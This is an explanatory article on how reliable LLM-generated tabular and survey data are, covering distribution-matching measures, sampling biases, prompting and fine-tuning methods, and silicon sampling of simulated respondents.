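# Using LLM-Generated Tabular Data in Place of Human-Collected Data: Reliability, Bias and Validation

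## What is an LLM-generated dataset, and what would it have to get right?

An LLM-generated dataset is a table whose values come from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead of from people. The researcher describes the table, the model writes it, and the result looks like the output of a survey, an experiment or a hospital's record system. Such data is attractive because participants are expensive and hard to find, and many studies use whoever is available. In *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) review the growing use of such data in the social sciences, most of it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They are skeptical of the suggestion, in a 2023 article by Grossmann and colleagues, that LLMs "may supplant human participants for data collection".

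A generated table can match human data in one respect and differ greatly from it in another, so nobody can judge it without first saying what it is for and which features have to be right.

### A table of 1,000 adults

Suppose a researcher wants to know how satisfied a country's adults are with their lives, and how strongly their satisfaction is related to income. The researcher needs a table of 1,000 adults with four columns: age group (18–34, 35–64, 65 and over), education (school only, vocational training, university degree), household income (lower, middle or upper band) and life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each row describes one adult, for example "35–64, vocational training, middle band, 7".

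The researcher uses these 1,000 adults to learn about the target population, which is every adult in the country. The quantity to estimate is a fact about that population, such as its average life satisfaction or the difference in average satisfaction between the upper and lower income bands.

The marginal distribution of a column is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring all other columns. For education it might be 50% school only, 30% vocational training and 20% degree. The joint distribution is how often each combination of values occurs across several columns. Three columns with 3 possible values each and one with 11 allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 11 = 297 combinations, so even a real sample of 1,000 people averages little more than three per combination. Such a sample therefore estimates the marginal distributions much more precisely than the joint distribution.

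The distinction matters because a table can have perfect marginals and still give the wrong answer. Cut income at the median, call anyone who reports 7 or more "satisfied", and imagine these counts:

| Group | Human data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half, satisfied | 150 | 250 |
| Poorer half, not satisfied | 350 | 250 |
| Richer half, satisfied | 350 | 250 |
| Richer half, not satisfied | 150 | 250 |

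Both tables contain 500 poorer and 500 richer adults, and in both, 500 of the 1,000 adults are satisfied, so checking one column at a time would reveal no problem. But in the human data 70% of the richer adults and 30% of the poorer adults are satisfied, a gap of 40 points, while in the generated data 50% of each group is satisfied. The generated table would therefore give a researcher the correct overall share of satisfied adults but mislead anyone studying the effect of money on satisfaction.

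### Total variation distance

A standard way to put a number on such differences is the total variation distance (TVD), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, give as the usual measure for columns made of categories. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If the real shares for education are 50, 30 and 20% and the generated shares are 70, 20 and 10%, then

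TVD = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.70| + |0.30 − 0.20| + |0.20 − 0.10|) = ½ × 0.40 = 0.20.

The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced row twice, once as a surplus in one category and once as a shortage in another. The result means that 200 of the 1,000 generated rows are in the wrong category. Moving 200 adults out of "school only", 100 into each of the other two groups, would make the column match. A TVD of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means no overlap.

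The same formula works on combinations of columns. For the four rows of the table above, it gives ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20, although the TVD of each column alone is 0. TVD ignores order, so a generated column that turned every 7 into an 8 would score as badly as one that turned every 7 into a 0. This is a reason to use other measures alongside it for a scale like life satisfaction.

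### How a language model produces a value

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word, or a number such as 7. As *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. When the model reaches the life satisfaction cell of a row, the text so far is the researcher's request and everything already written in the table, and the next token is a number from 0 to 10.

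A setting called temperature controls how spread out the draws are. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting it, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses the sentence opening "The dog chased" with three possible continuations. Its scores give these probabilities:

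| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 86% | 66% | 50% |
| ball | 1.0 | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| car | 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Raising the temperature may not be enough to fix generated answers that bunch together, because instruction tuning also narrows their spread. In this tuning, developers take a model trained only to continue text and train it further on instructions and good replies to them, which makes it a better assistant. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, once per call, in 200 separate calls. The options came up in roughly 98, 2 and 1% of calls, a TVD of about 0.48 from the requested probabilities.

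They traced much of the failure to instruction tuning. In three families of small open models, they compared the version trained only on text with the version tuned to follow instructions. Over five stated distributions, the untuned versions had a mean TVD of 0.19 to 0.20, and the tuned versions had means of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model at each stage of training, TVD rose with every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase.

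Adjusting the temperature cannot undo this. In some of the tests with GPT-4o, the leading option outscored the runner-up by 14 points on the scale in the table above, which means odds of more than a million to one. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. On several newer models, researchers can no longer change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default.

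Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could sample from 15 textbook distributions. When each model gave one value per call over 1,000 calls, 10 of the 11 failed on all 15 distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 values in a single reply, which is closer to writing a table, the median model passed on about one and the best on six. A model that can see its earlier values can partly balance them, but over long lists the values drift from the target distribution again. The test was strict. With 1,000 draws, a model would fail if it gave 66% where the instruction called for 70%, an error many researchers could accept. The audit dates from January 2026 and does not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

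Researchers can also work around the sampling fault. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions in one reply with a mean TVD of 0.03, against 0.52 for plain draws from the same distributions one at a time. A researcher can therefore ask the model for shares, or for a short program, and leave the drawing to an ordinary random number generator. But in all these tests the experimenter supplied the right shares. Nobody supplies them for the table of 1,000 adults, so even a perfect sampler would only reproduce the model's own shares more faithfully, including any errors in them.

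### A plausible row is not an observation

If the example row (35–64, vocational training, middle band, 7) came from a survey, the 7 would be there because a particular person looked at their life and chose it. Had that person been unhappier, they would probably have chosen a lower number. In a generated table, the 7 is there because it was a likely continuation of the text, and nothing about any living adult would have changed it. As Rossi and colleagues put it, developers train LLMs to predict likely words, not to produce faithful data, and a number from such a model is still a piece of text.

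Reading through the rows is therefore a poor check. A thousand copies of that one row would pass, since each is believable, but the table would be useless.

The usual way of calculating error from sample size also fails for generated data. If answers in the population have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen adults has a standard error of about 0.06. For 100,000 rows from a model, the computed standard error drops to 0.006. But if the model's rows center on 6.9 and the country's true average is 6.2, the extra rows make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 6.2. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error of values from separate calls as the sum of noise, which shrinks as the number of draws grows, and a fixed mismatch between the model's distribution and the real one, which more draws do not reduce.

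### Older synthetic data had a table behind it

Statisticians were publishing simulated records long before language models existed, and under stricter rules. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed that statistical agencies release simulated data in place of confidential data. In the procedure Reiter describes in *Synthetic Data*, the agency draws new units from its list of the population, fills in their survey answers using statistical models fitted to the real answers, and releases several versions of the result. Analysts run their calculation on each version, and the variation between versions helps them account for the uncertainty that the simulation adds. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, date the first application to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve Board replaced some monetary values in its Survey of Consumer Finances with simulated ones.

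Reiter describes how the US Census Bureau built a synthetic version of its database of American businesses, whose real values it could not legally publish. It modeled one column after another, each conditional on those before it. For the table of adults the same recipe would be

P(age) × P(education | age) × P(income | age, education) × P(satisfaction | age, education, income).

An LLM that writes a row from left to right follows the same scheme, since each new token depends on everything before it. But the agency estimates each factor from the confidential table, while the LLM's probabilities come from what its training text contained about age, money and happiness, as modified by later tuning.

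Reiter states plainly that, with the older method, any relationship missing from the fitted model is also missing from the synthetic data. The agency can check for such gaps because it holds the real table. Before release, the Census Bureau compared total payroll by industry and the number of jobs created each year in the real and synthetic versions. An LLM can generate a table without starting from a real one, which leaves no original to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Barr and colleagues, who had GPT-4o generate records of surgical patients without any example rows. That team still had to compare the records with real ones to judge their quality. Researchers can also show an LLM some real rows, or train it further on them, which brings the method closer to Rubin's.

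### What each use demands

Generated data has to get the least right when it is used for piloting. The researcher generates the table of adults before the survey goes out, to test the questionnaire and the analysis code, and it hardly matters if the average satisfaction is wrong. But the spread of the answers matters if the researcher uses the pilot to decide how many people to recruit. If real answers have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two income groups takes about 700 people per group, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. If the generated answers have a standard deviation of 1, the same calculation gives about 175, and a real study of that size will probably miss the difference.

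Generated data has to meet the highest standard when it replaces respondents. Researchers usually give the model descriptions of people to answer as, called simulated respondents, and treat the result as a finding about the country. The estimate itself has to be right for the target population and for every subgroup they report, and they have no human answers on hand to check it against.

Enlarging a small sample with generated rows still relies on the model, even though some of the data are real. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 real adults and generates 900 similar ones. Imitating 100 people adds no information about the rest of the country, so anything new in the generated rows comes from the model and has to be correct. Analyzing the result as 1,000 respondents would shrink the standard errors by a factor of about three without justification.

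When an agency releases synthetic data to avoid exposing people, outside analysts will run calculations that it cannot foresee, so the whole joint distribution should be close to the real one. But it can be too close, since an exact copy has a TVD of 0 and protects nobody. Reiter gives the example of a confidential file with four yes/no columns in which exactly one person has "no" in all four. If the agency draws synthetic rows using the real frequencies, a row of four "no"s can appear only because that person exists. An LLM that has never received the file cannot reveal its rows in this way, unless they were in its training text, but it is also unlikely to match the file closely.

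When the data is for training a predictive model, the marginals can even be wrong on purpose. Suppose a health service wants to predict which adults will report a satisfaction of 3 or less. Few people do, so a generator that produces many more of them gives the model more examples to learn from. The relation between the other columns and the outcome still has to be right, for unusual people as well as typical ones. Unusual people are a likely weak point. Zhang and colleagues warn that LLM generators tend to overproduce common patterns and lose rare combinations, and that loss had not been explicitly measured for any of the seven tabular methods they audited.

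## How does a language model produce a table from a description or example rows?

A researcher who wants the table of 1,000 adults can describe its columns to the model, add some real rows to the description, train the model further on real rows, or ask it for a program that generates the rows. These methods differ mostly in how much real data they need. When a method uses little or no real data, the proportions in the table have to come from what the model learned in training.

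### Describing the columns

The simplest prompt gives the model a schema, which lists the columns, the type of each, and the values it may take. For the running example, the schema would name age group, education, household income and life satisfaction, list the permitted values of the first three, and set a range of 0 to 10 for the last. The prompt also specifies an output format so that a program can read the reply. Common choices are CSV, which puts each adult on one line with commas between the values, and JSON, which repeats the column name beside every value. JSON takes more tokens, but it makes a value in the wrong column easier to catch.

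The accuracy of a generated table depends heavily on how the researcher splits the work into calls. Sidorenko (2025), in *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o generate 10,000 Californians, each with an age group and an ethnic group, and compared them with Census Bureau estimates for 2023. When the prompt asked for a complete table, GPT-4o spread the six ethnic groups almost evenly. It made 18% of children Latino and 14.5% Native American, while the Census figures are 52% and 0.4%. The total variation distance (TVD) for children was 0.41. The table also lost the relation between age and ethnicity. The real Latino share falls from 52% among children to 22% among people aged 65 and over, but the generated share stayed between 15% and 19% at every age.

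Asking GPT-4o for one cell per call produced the opposite error. In the data it generated, 99.7% of 25- to 54-year-olds were Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with a real figure of 17.7%.

Every call for the first cell of a row uses the same text, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so call 5,000 starts from the same probabilities as call 1. If those probabilities are skewed, as when GPT-4o picked a 50% option in 98% of separate calls, one category nearly fills the column. A survey interviewer with quotas would stop recruiting from a group once it was full, but a fixed prompt has no such limit. Because each cell depends on the cells before it, a skewed first column also skews the later ones.

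Sidorenko got much closer by asking GPT-4o for probabilities and sampling from them with ordinary code. The first prompt asks for the share of each age group, and five more ask for the ethnic shares within each age group. For children, the result was 48% Latino and 1% Native American, a TVD of about 0.06. These six calls are enough for a table of any length. The same method would take 40 calls for the 1,000 adults: one for age, 3 for education at each age, 9 for income and 27 for life satisfaction. Filling the table cell by cell would take 4,000. The advantage shrinks on wide tables because each added column multiplies the combinations to ask about, and the researcher soon has to decide which columns to leave out of the prompts.

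*BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in data on human behavior. Most of the general-purpose models it tested came closer to the human distribution when prompted for the whole distribution than when sampled one answer at a time. Models trained specifically on behavioral data tended to show the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when prompted for the distribution.

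California's population is a favorable test, though, because its makeup is a published statistic that may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. The joint distribution of income and life satisfaction in a smaller country is much less likely to be there.

### Batches and rejected rows

Most pipelines ask for several rows per call, which is cheaper and puts the earlier rows into the text the model is continuing. Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit on the easiest target, numbers spread evenly over a range. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far values would have to move for the two distributions to match. The error was about 0.01 when a model wrote the numbers in one batch and about 0.15 when each came from a separate call. The drift over long lists began after about 1,000 values.

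Generating values in batches also causes problems. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models told to write 1,024 values often returned a different number. They sometimes reproduced evenly spread distributions reasonably well, but not bell curves, and each bell-curve batch began with a value from the same very narrow range. A researcher who assembles the 1,000 adults from 40 batches of 25 may therefore get 40 nearly identical first adults.

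The pipeline in *When Tables Leak* (2025) sends Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, up to 32 real rows with summary statistics for each column and asks for new rows in JSON. If the reply does not parse or has the wrong number of rows, the program asks again, up to five times. It then joins the valid batches and trims the result to length. Varying the prompt between batches also helps avoid duplicates. Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) warn in *TAGAL* that resubmitting an identical conversation to reach the desired number of rows can produce more of them, and two of their three methods put fresh example rows into each new prompt.

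A program can also throw out single rows that break the schema, such as an adult with a life satisfaction of 12, and request replacements. This guarantees only that each remaining row is possible, and it can distort the table. If a model garbles "vocational training" more often than "university degree", the vocational group will end up too small. Some methods filter further. One that Zhang and colleagues describe, CLLM, scores each generated row for confidence and uncertainty and drops the doubtful ones.

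### Adding real rows to the prompt

If the researcher has already interviewed 80 real adults, they can put those adults' rows in the prompt below the schema as in-context examples, and the model then writes more rows in the same style. The model's parameters don't change, so it can learn from the 80 adults' data only through the prompt.

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the output as a blend:

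generated distribution ≈ (1 − α) × the model's prior + α × the distribution the model takes from the examples.

The prior is what the model produces from the same prompt with no examples, and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the example rows. For example, 60% of the adults generated without examples might have a university degree, compared with 20% in the 80 real rows. With α at 0.75, the table will show about 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30%, which is still 10 points too high.

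The team tested this on four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using example rows they built themselves to control the share of a given group. The group's share in the output rose linearly with its share in the examples, and the slope became steeper as the number of examples grew from 20 to 80. Relations between columns in the examples also appeared in the output. When the examples gave more women a high income, the share of high earners rose among generated women and stayed near 50% among men. Skewed example rows therefore produce a skewed table. Recasens and colleagues did not estimate α itself, so the formula is a way of thinking about the process that the linear results support.

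A single α for the whole table does not fit the results of Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*. They used three public tables: credit card transactions (1.3 million rows), the Adult table of US census records (32,561) and a bank's marketing records (11,162). Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, generated 10,000 rows for each setting, one row per call, with 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 real rows in the prompt. The examples stayed the same throughout a run, and the program discarded invalid rows and drew them again. The team ran everything three times. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average TVD per column was:

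| Table | Type of column | No examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Numerical | 0.492 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Credit card | Categorical | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.378 |
| Adult | Numerical | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.158 |
| Adult | Categorical | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.153 |
| Bank | Numerical | 0.439 | 0.216 | 0.127 |
| Bank | Categorical | 0.353 | 0.261 | 0.147 |

Ten examples removed most of the error in the numerical columns. Without examples, the numbers were badly wrong even though the prompt gave summary statistics for those columns, such as the mean and quartiles for the credit card table. Mistral-7B showed the same quick drop, from between 0.41 and 0.43 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Neither model improved consistently with more than ten examples.

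The remaining categorical error was largest in columns with many values. With 100 examples, the 15 columns with nine or fewer values had a TVD of at most 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.16 for Mistral-7B. The eight columns with 12 to 494 values all had a TVD of at least 0.21. The month column in the bank table had a TVD of 0.38 for one model and 0.58 for the other, even though it has only 12 values and the prompt listed them all. The 494-value job column in the credit card table had the highest TVD, at 0.83 and 0.90 for the two models.

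Some error is unavoidable because 100 rows are a small sample. The team calculated that a generator exactly copying the frequencies of 100 random rows would have a TVD of 0.12 to 0.14 on the columns with 12 to 16 values. The models had a TVD of 0.21 to 0.58 on the same columns, so they used the examples poorly. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in and interpret it as the frequencies staying close to what the model learned in training. In terms of the blend, α would have to be high for numbers and low for categories with many values.

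The job column's TVD is less informative than it looks. The prompt described the column only as a realistic English job title, so without examples none of the generated titles matched the table's wording and the TVD was 1. The most common job makes up just 0.75% of the records, so the jobs in 100 examples cover at most 75% of them, and a generator that used only those jobs could not get a TVD below 0.25.

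The prompt also gave statistics for the numerical columns but, apart from the fraud, income and deposit labels, no frequencies for the categories. A researcher who has the frequencies can include them, as Ronval and colleagues do, and this might reduce the lock-in. However, a model may not reproduce the frequencies it is given. The credit card prompt gave a fraud rate of 0.58%, which should have produced about 58 frauds in 10,000 rows, but neither model produced any, no matter how many examples the prompt included.

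In that last case, the sampling settings may have caused the problem as much as the models did. The study set top-p, a common sampling setting, to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. A model that correctly put the chance of fraud at 0.58% could then never generate a fraudulent record, unless the rest of the record made fraud much more likely. This setting is worth checking first when generating rare cases.

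When there are few examples, the choice of examples also matters. Without examples, Qwen2.5-7B had a TVD of 0.12 on gender in the credit card table. One example raised it to 0.40 and five raised it to 0.51, which means the share of women was off by about 50 percentage points. It fell to 0.06 only with 100 examples. This is probably because all 10,000 calls in a run reused the same few rows, so any chance imbalance in those rows affected every draw. Recasens and colleagues drew new examples after every ten calls, which should average out such imbalances.

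Both models in the lock-in study are small and date from 2024, and most researchers now use far larger ones. There is some reason to expect larger models to follow examples better. Of the four models that Recasens and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter one reproduced the relation between gender and income most strongly, although those columns have only two values each. The 2026 tests on frontier models examined related questions. Zhao and colleagues included frontier models in their audit, and the failures they found with separate calls suggest that a larger model alone will not fix a pipeline that makes one call per row. It is still unknown whether a frontier model would also get the frequencies of a 15-value column wrong after reading 100 examples.

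### Fine-tuning on rows written as sentences

Fine-tuning can use far more rows than fit in a prompt. The best-known method is GReaT, introduced by Borisov, Seßler and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*. It first turns every real row into a sentence. The adult from the running example becomes "Age group is 35–64, Education is vocational training, Income is middle band, Life satisfaction is 7". The model then learns to predict each next token of these sentences, as it did in its original training, and its predictions move toward the frequencies in the table. Keeping the column names in the text lets the model draw on what it has already learned about words such as "education" and "income".

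Before training, GReaT shuffles the order of the columns in every sentence, so the same adult might appear as "Life satisfaction is 7, Age group is 35–64, ...". A table's columns have no natural order, but a sentence puts them in one, which the model could mistake for a pattern. Shuffling also lets the model start from any column. The researcher can write "Income is upper band, Life satisfaction is 2" and have the model fill in the age and education of people with high incomes and low life satisfaction, without training it again. For an ordinary table, the program draws the value of one column from its frequencies in the real data, and the model completes the row.

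For GReaT, Borisov and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2, with 355 million and 82 million parameters. Fewer than 1% of the generated rows were invalid, usually because the model had altered a category, for example by writing "Adm clerical" for "Adm-clerical". The language model's general training helped make the rows more realistic. The team tested this by training a classifier to tell generated rows from real ones, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. On the Adult table, the classifier was right 99% of the time when GReaT started from an untrained network and 70% when it started from a pretrained one. The untrained start was better only on the smallest of the four tables.

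In the same tests, the generated rows were more useful for training predictive models on three of the four tables when the columns kept a fixed order than when they were shuffled. *Privately generating tabular data using language models* (2023) also found a fixed order better than a random one. Its explanation is that a fixed order lets the model concentrate on a few precise dependencies, though the original column order may also happen to be a sensible one.

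*Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation* (Xu, Yousuf and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on columns in random order can cause errors. One of its tables lists a US state with a latitude and longitude, which together determine the state. In 8.2% of the rows GReaT generated, the state did not match the coordinates. The rate was 0.5% for Colorado, which is a rectangle, and 22.3% for West Virginia, which has a very irregular outline. The paper's alternative method looks for columns that determine others and uses those links to choose one fixed order for training. In this table the state comes first, so the model only has to place a point inside a state it has already named. The overall error fell to 2.9% and West Virginia's to 3.4%. However, a model trained on one order cannot start from an arbitrary column.

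Fine-tuning also costs more than prompting. Xu and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4 on 50,000 rows with five columns costs about $300. *TabuLa* (2023) cuts GReaT's training time by 46% on average, mainly by writing each row in fewer tokens. Fine-tuning can be impossible for very wide tables, because each row has to fit into the model's context window.

The extra data helps with columns that have many values. Pelusi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of added ones. With 10% of each table, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average categorical TVD of 0.065 on the credit card table, 0.034 on Adult and 0.032 on the bank table. These values are 4.5 to 5.8 times lower than with 100 examples in the prompt. The sampling settings were the same, so they cannot explain much of the lock-in. Training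 on 50% of the table improved these figures only slightly. Frauds reappeared, but at only about 9 per 10,000 rows after training on 10% of the table and 15 after training on 50%, when 58 were expected.

Mistral-7B did worse with the same procedure. It failed to produce a valid row in 41% of its attempts after training on 10% of the credit card table, and produced no valid rows in 1,000 attempts after training on 50%. The team tried only one set of training settings per model, so poor tuning may explain these failures.

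The fine-tuned models also produced rows closer to real people's records. Using numerical columns only, the team divided the average distance from a generated row to its nearest real row by the average distance between a real row and its nearest real neighbor. This ratio was above 1 in every prompted setting and between 0.57 and 0.99 in every fine-tuned one. A low ratio suggests a privacy risk, but two standard attacks that try to work out which real rows the model trained on did barely better than guessing. Prompting is not always safer, because with 100 examples it sometimes yielded more near-copies of real rows than fine-tuning did, and the examples themselves are real records that go to whoever runs the model.

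The smallest training set in the study had 1,116 rows. A researcher with that many interviews already has roughly the table the model was supposed to supply, so fine-tuning is better for sharing or enlarging a dataset than for avoiding a survey.

### Asking for a program

The model can also write code that generates the rows. For the 1,000 adults, the program would hold a table of age shares, a table of education shares for each age group, and so on down to life satisfaction. As with stated probabilities, this avoids the lopsided draws. In *FASTGEN* (2025), a model writes such a script from column descriptions alone, and the script can then generate any number of rows without further requests to the model. The individual columns were more varied and realistic than when the model wrote the rows itself.

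Programs that a model writes without seeing any data tend to be crude. In a diabetes example from *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), the model first proposed 11 columns, such as age, glucose and insulin. It then wrote a function that draws each column from a bell curve with its ends cut off or from a flat range, and added three rules for who counts as diabetic, such as glucose above 120 with a body mass index above 30. Unless the function links the columns in some other way, patients' weight and insulin are unrelated in the generated table. Giving the model some real rows helps, but it still tends to reuse the same method. In *From Data to Program* (2026), the model saw a 50-row excerpt and could design the program freely, and it almost always chose a Gaussian mixture, which adds several bell curves together. The results were good on that paper's tables, which contained only numbers.

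Two 2026 systems give a stronger model a summary of the whole table. One, GenScript (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesis Without Training*), uses GPT-5.6. An ordinary script first records each column's frequencies or range and the correlations between columns. GPT-5.6 uses this profile to propose rules that link the columns, and the system checks the rules against the real rows. A coding agent then writes a sampler that recalculates or redraws any value that breaks a rule. Building the generator took at most about two minutes.

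On four tables, GenScript scored 0.87 to 0.98 out of 1 for the similarity of single columns, close to the scores of three trained generators. For relations between pairs of columns it scored 0.75 to 0.90, lower than all three on every table, because the program contains only the relations written into it. It always followed the rules it did contain. The Adult table, for example, records education both as a diploma and as a number of years. All three trained generators produced some impossible combinations of the two, in one case in 61% of rows, and GenScript produced none.

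A better summary can give the model more of the relations between columns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, fit decision trees that predict columns from one another and send the trees' rules to Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the raw rows or the column names. The model writes ten candidate programs, and the system runs them locally and keeps the best. Over 12 tables, the average error on pairs of columns was 3.9%, compared with 4.9% for the next best generative method. The team left SMOTE out of this ranking because it blends pairs of real records and stays very close to them. Users can also edit the finished program. In the Adult example, a user who does not want sex to influence occupation can delete it from the list of predictors and run the code again.

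## How does a language model answer a questionnaire as many different people?

Three of the four columns in the table of 1,000 adults are age, education and income, and census offices already publish figures on these. A researcher can therefore draw 1,000 profiles from a census or an existing survey and ask the model only for the fourth column, life satisfaction. Each profile becomes a persona, a description of the person the model answers as. Researchers often call a set of these simulated respondents and their answers a silicon sample.

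Taking the profiles from real data prevents the error GPT-4o made when it generated its own mix of Californians. But the researcher wanted to learn how satisfaction varies with age, education and income, and that pattern still has to come from the model.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They used GPT-3, a 2020 model not tuned to follow instructions, so they wrote each persona as a first-person text for the model to continue, typically something like "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." They took the details from real participants in US surveys, mainly the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters.

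The reasoning behind these backstories is a simple sum:

share voting for a candidate = sum over all backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory).

Left to itself, GPT-3 would use the mix of people in its training text, and internet users are not a representative sample of voters. Silicon sampling replaces P(backstory) with the mix in the survey. The result is right only if P(vote | backstory) is also right. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

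1. Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
2. Backward continuity: a reader can infer key facts about the persona from the response.
3. Forward continuity: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: the responses show the same relations between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data.

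"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for how closely a model must match human responses, and instead calls for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. In the paper's first test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists.

For the best-known result, on voting, each backstory gave up to ten facts, including party and ideology, and ended with a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The team recorded the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names. To compare each answer with that of the matching person, they counted a probability above 0.5 for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote.

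| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Same vote as matching person | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they estimate how strongly two underlying leanings are related from two yes/no answers. They are high, but the backstory already gave the person's party, and strong partisans nearly always vote for their party. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans. Among independents in 2020 it matched 53%, little better than chance, although political scientists also find this group hard to predict. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result, but it could have included reports of the earlier elections.

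A third test gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real survey answers and asked for the twelfth. The associations between answers were close to the human ones, but predicting one answer from eleven real ones is easier than inventing a whole consistent respondent. The paper covered only US politics and stated that fidelity does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual, but it suggested using such models "prior to or in the absence of human data".

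At about the same time, the economist John Horton gave language models preferences and put them through classic economic experiments, such as dividing money with a stranger. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports that the responses of this "homo silicus" agreed qualitatively with the published human findings.

### From a list of people to a table

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) describes a current pipeline. It used data from the 2,012 adults in the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. A template turned 14 facts about each adult into a short description, or persona, including age, sex, citizenship, marriage, children, home language, education, work, class, religion and ethnicity. The prompt began with an introduction adapted from the survey interviewer's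 script, which set the year as 2020. This was followed by the persona, then an example of the answer format ("Q1|5"), then the questions with numbered options. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, answered 30 times for each persona, and a program saved the replies as 60,360 rows.

Most prompts of this kind have similar parts. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists the background, the respondent's profile, the conditions relevant to the question, the task and the answer format.

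If the personas do not match the population, the researcher weights the rows. The weight for a group is its share of the population divided by its share of the personas. If adults under 35 make up 30% of the country but 60% of the personas, each of them gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and each older adult gets 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75.

Weights can only correct the mix of people. Suppose real satisfaction averages 6.0 among young adults and 7.0 among older adults, which gives 6.7 for the country, while the model's answers average 7.0 and 7.5. The model's panel averages 7.2 before weighting and 7.35 after. Weighting corrects the age mix but moves the estimate further from 6.7, because the surplus of less satisfied young adults had offset part of the model's error. Tigre and Souto distinguish between these two faults as the wrong people and the wrong answers. Correcting the wrong answers requires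 answers from humans.

The researcher also makes many choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, varied four: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and the method of sampling an answer from the scale. Simulated answers can vary widely with these choices, so it matters whether the researcher made them before or after seeing the human data.

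### Asking questions one at a time or together

Many studies send each question in a fresh call, with the persona repeated and no record of earlier answers. This avoids question-order effects but loses the correlation between answers from respondents with the same persona. If 100 simulated adults share a persona, and each has a 60% chance of reporting high life satisfaction and a 60% chance of reporting happiness, about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% will report both when the questions are sent separately. Real people with that profile might report each at the same 60% rate, but 55% might report both, since satisfied people are usually happy too. Answers can still be correlated across different personas, for example if richer personas are both more satisfied and happier.

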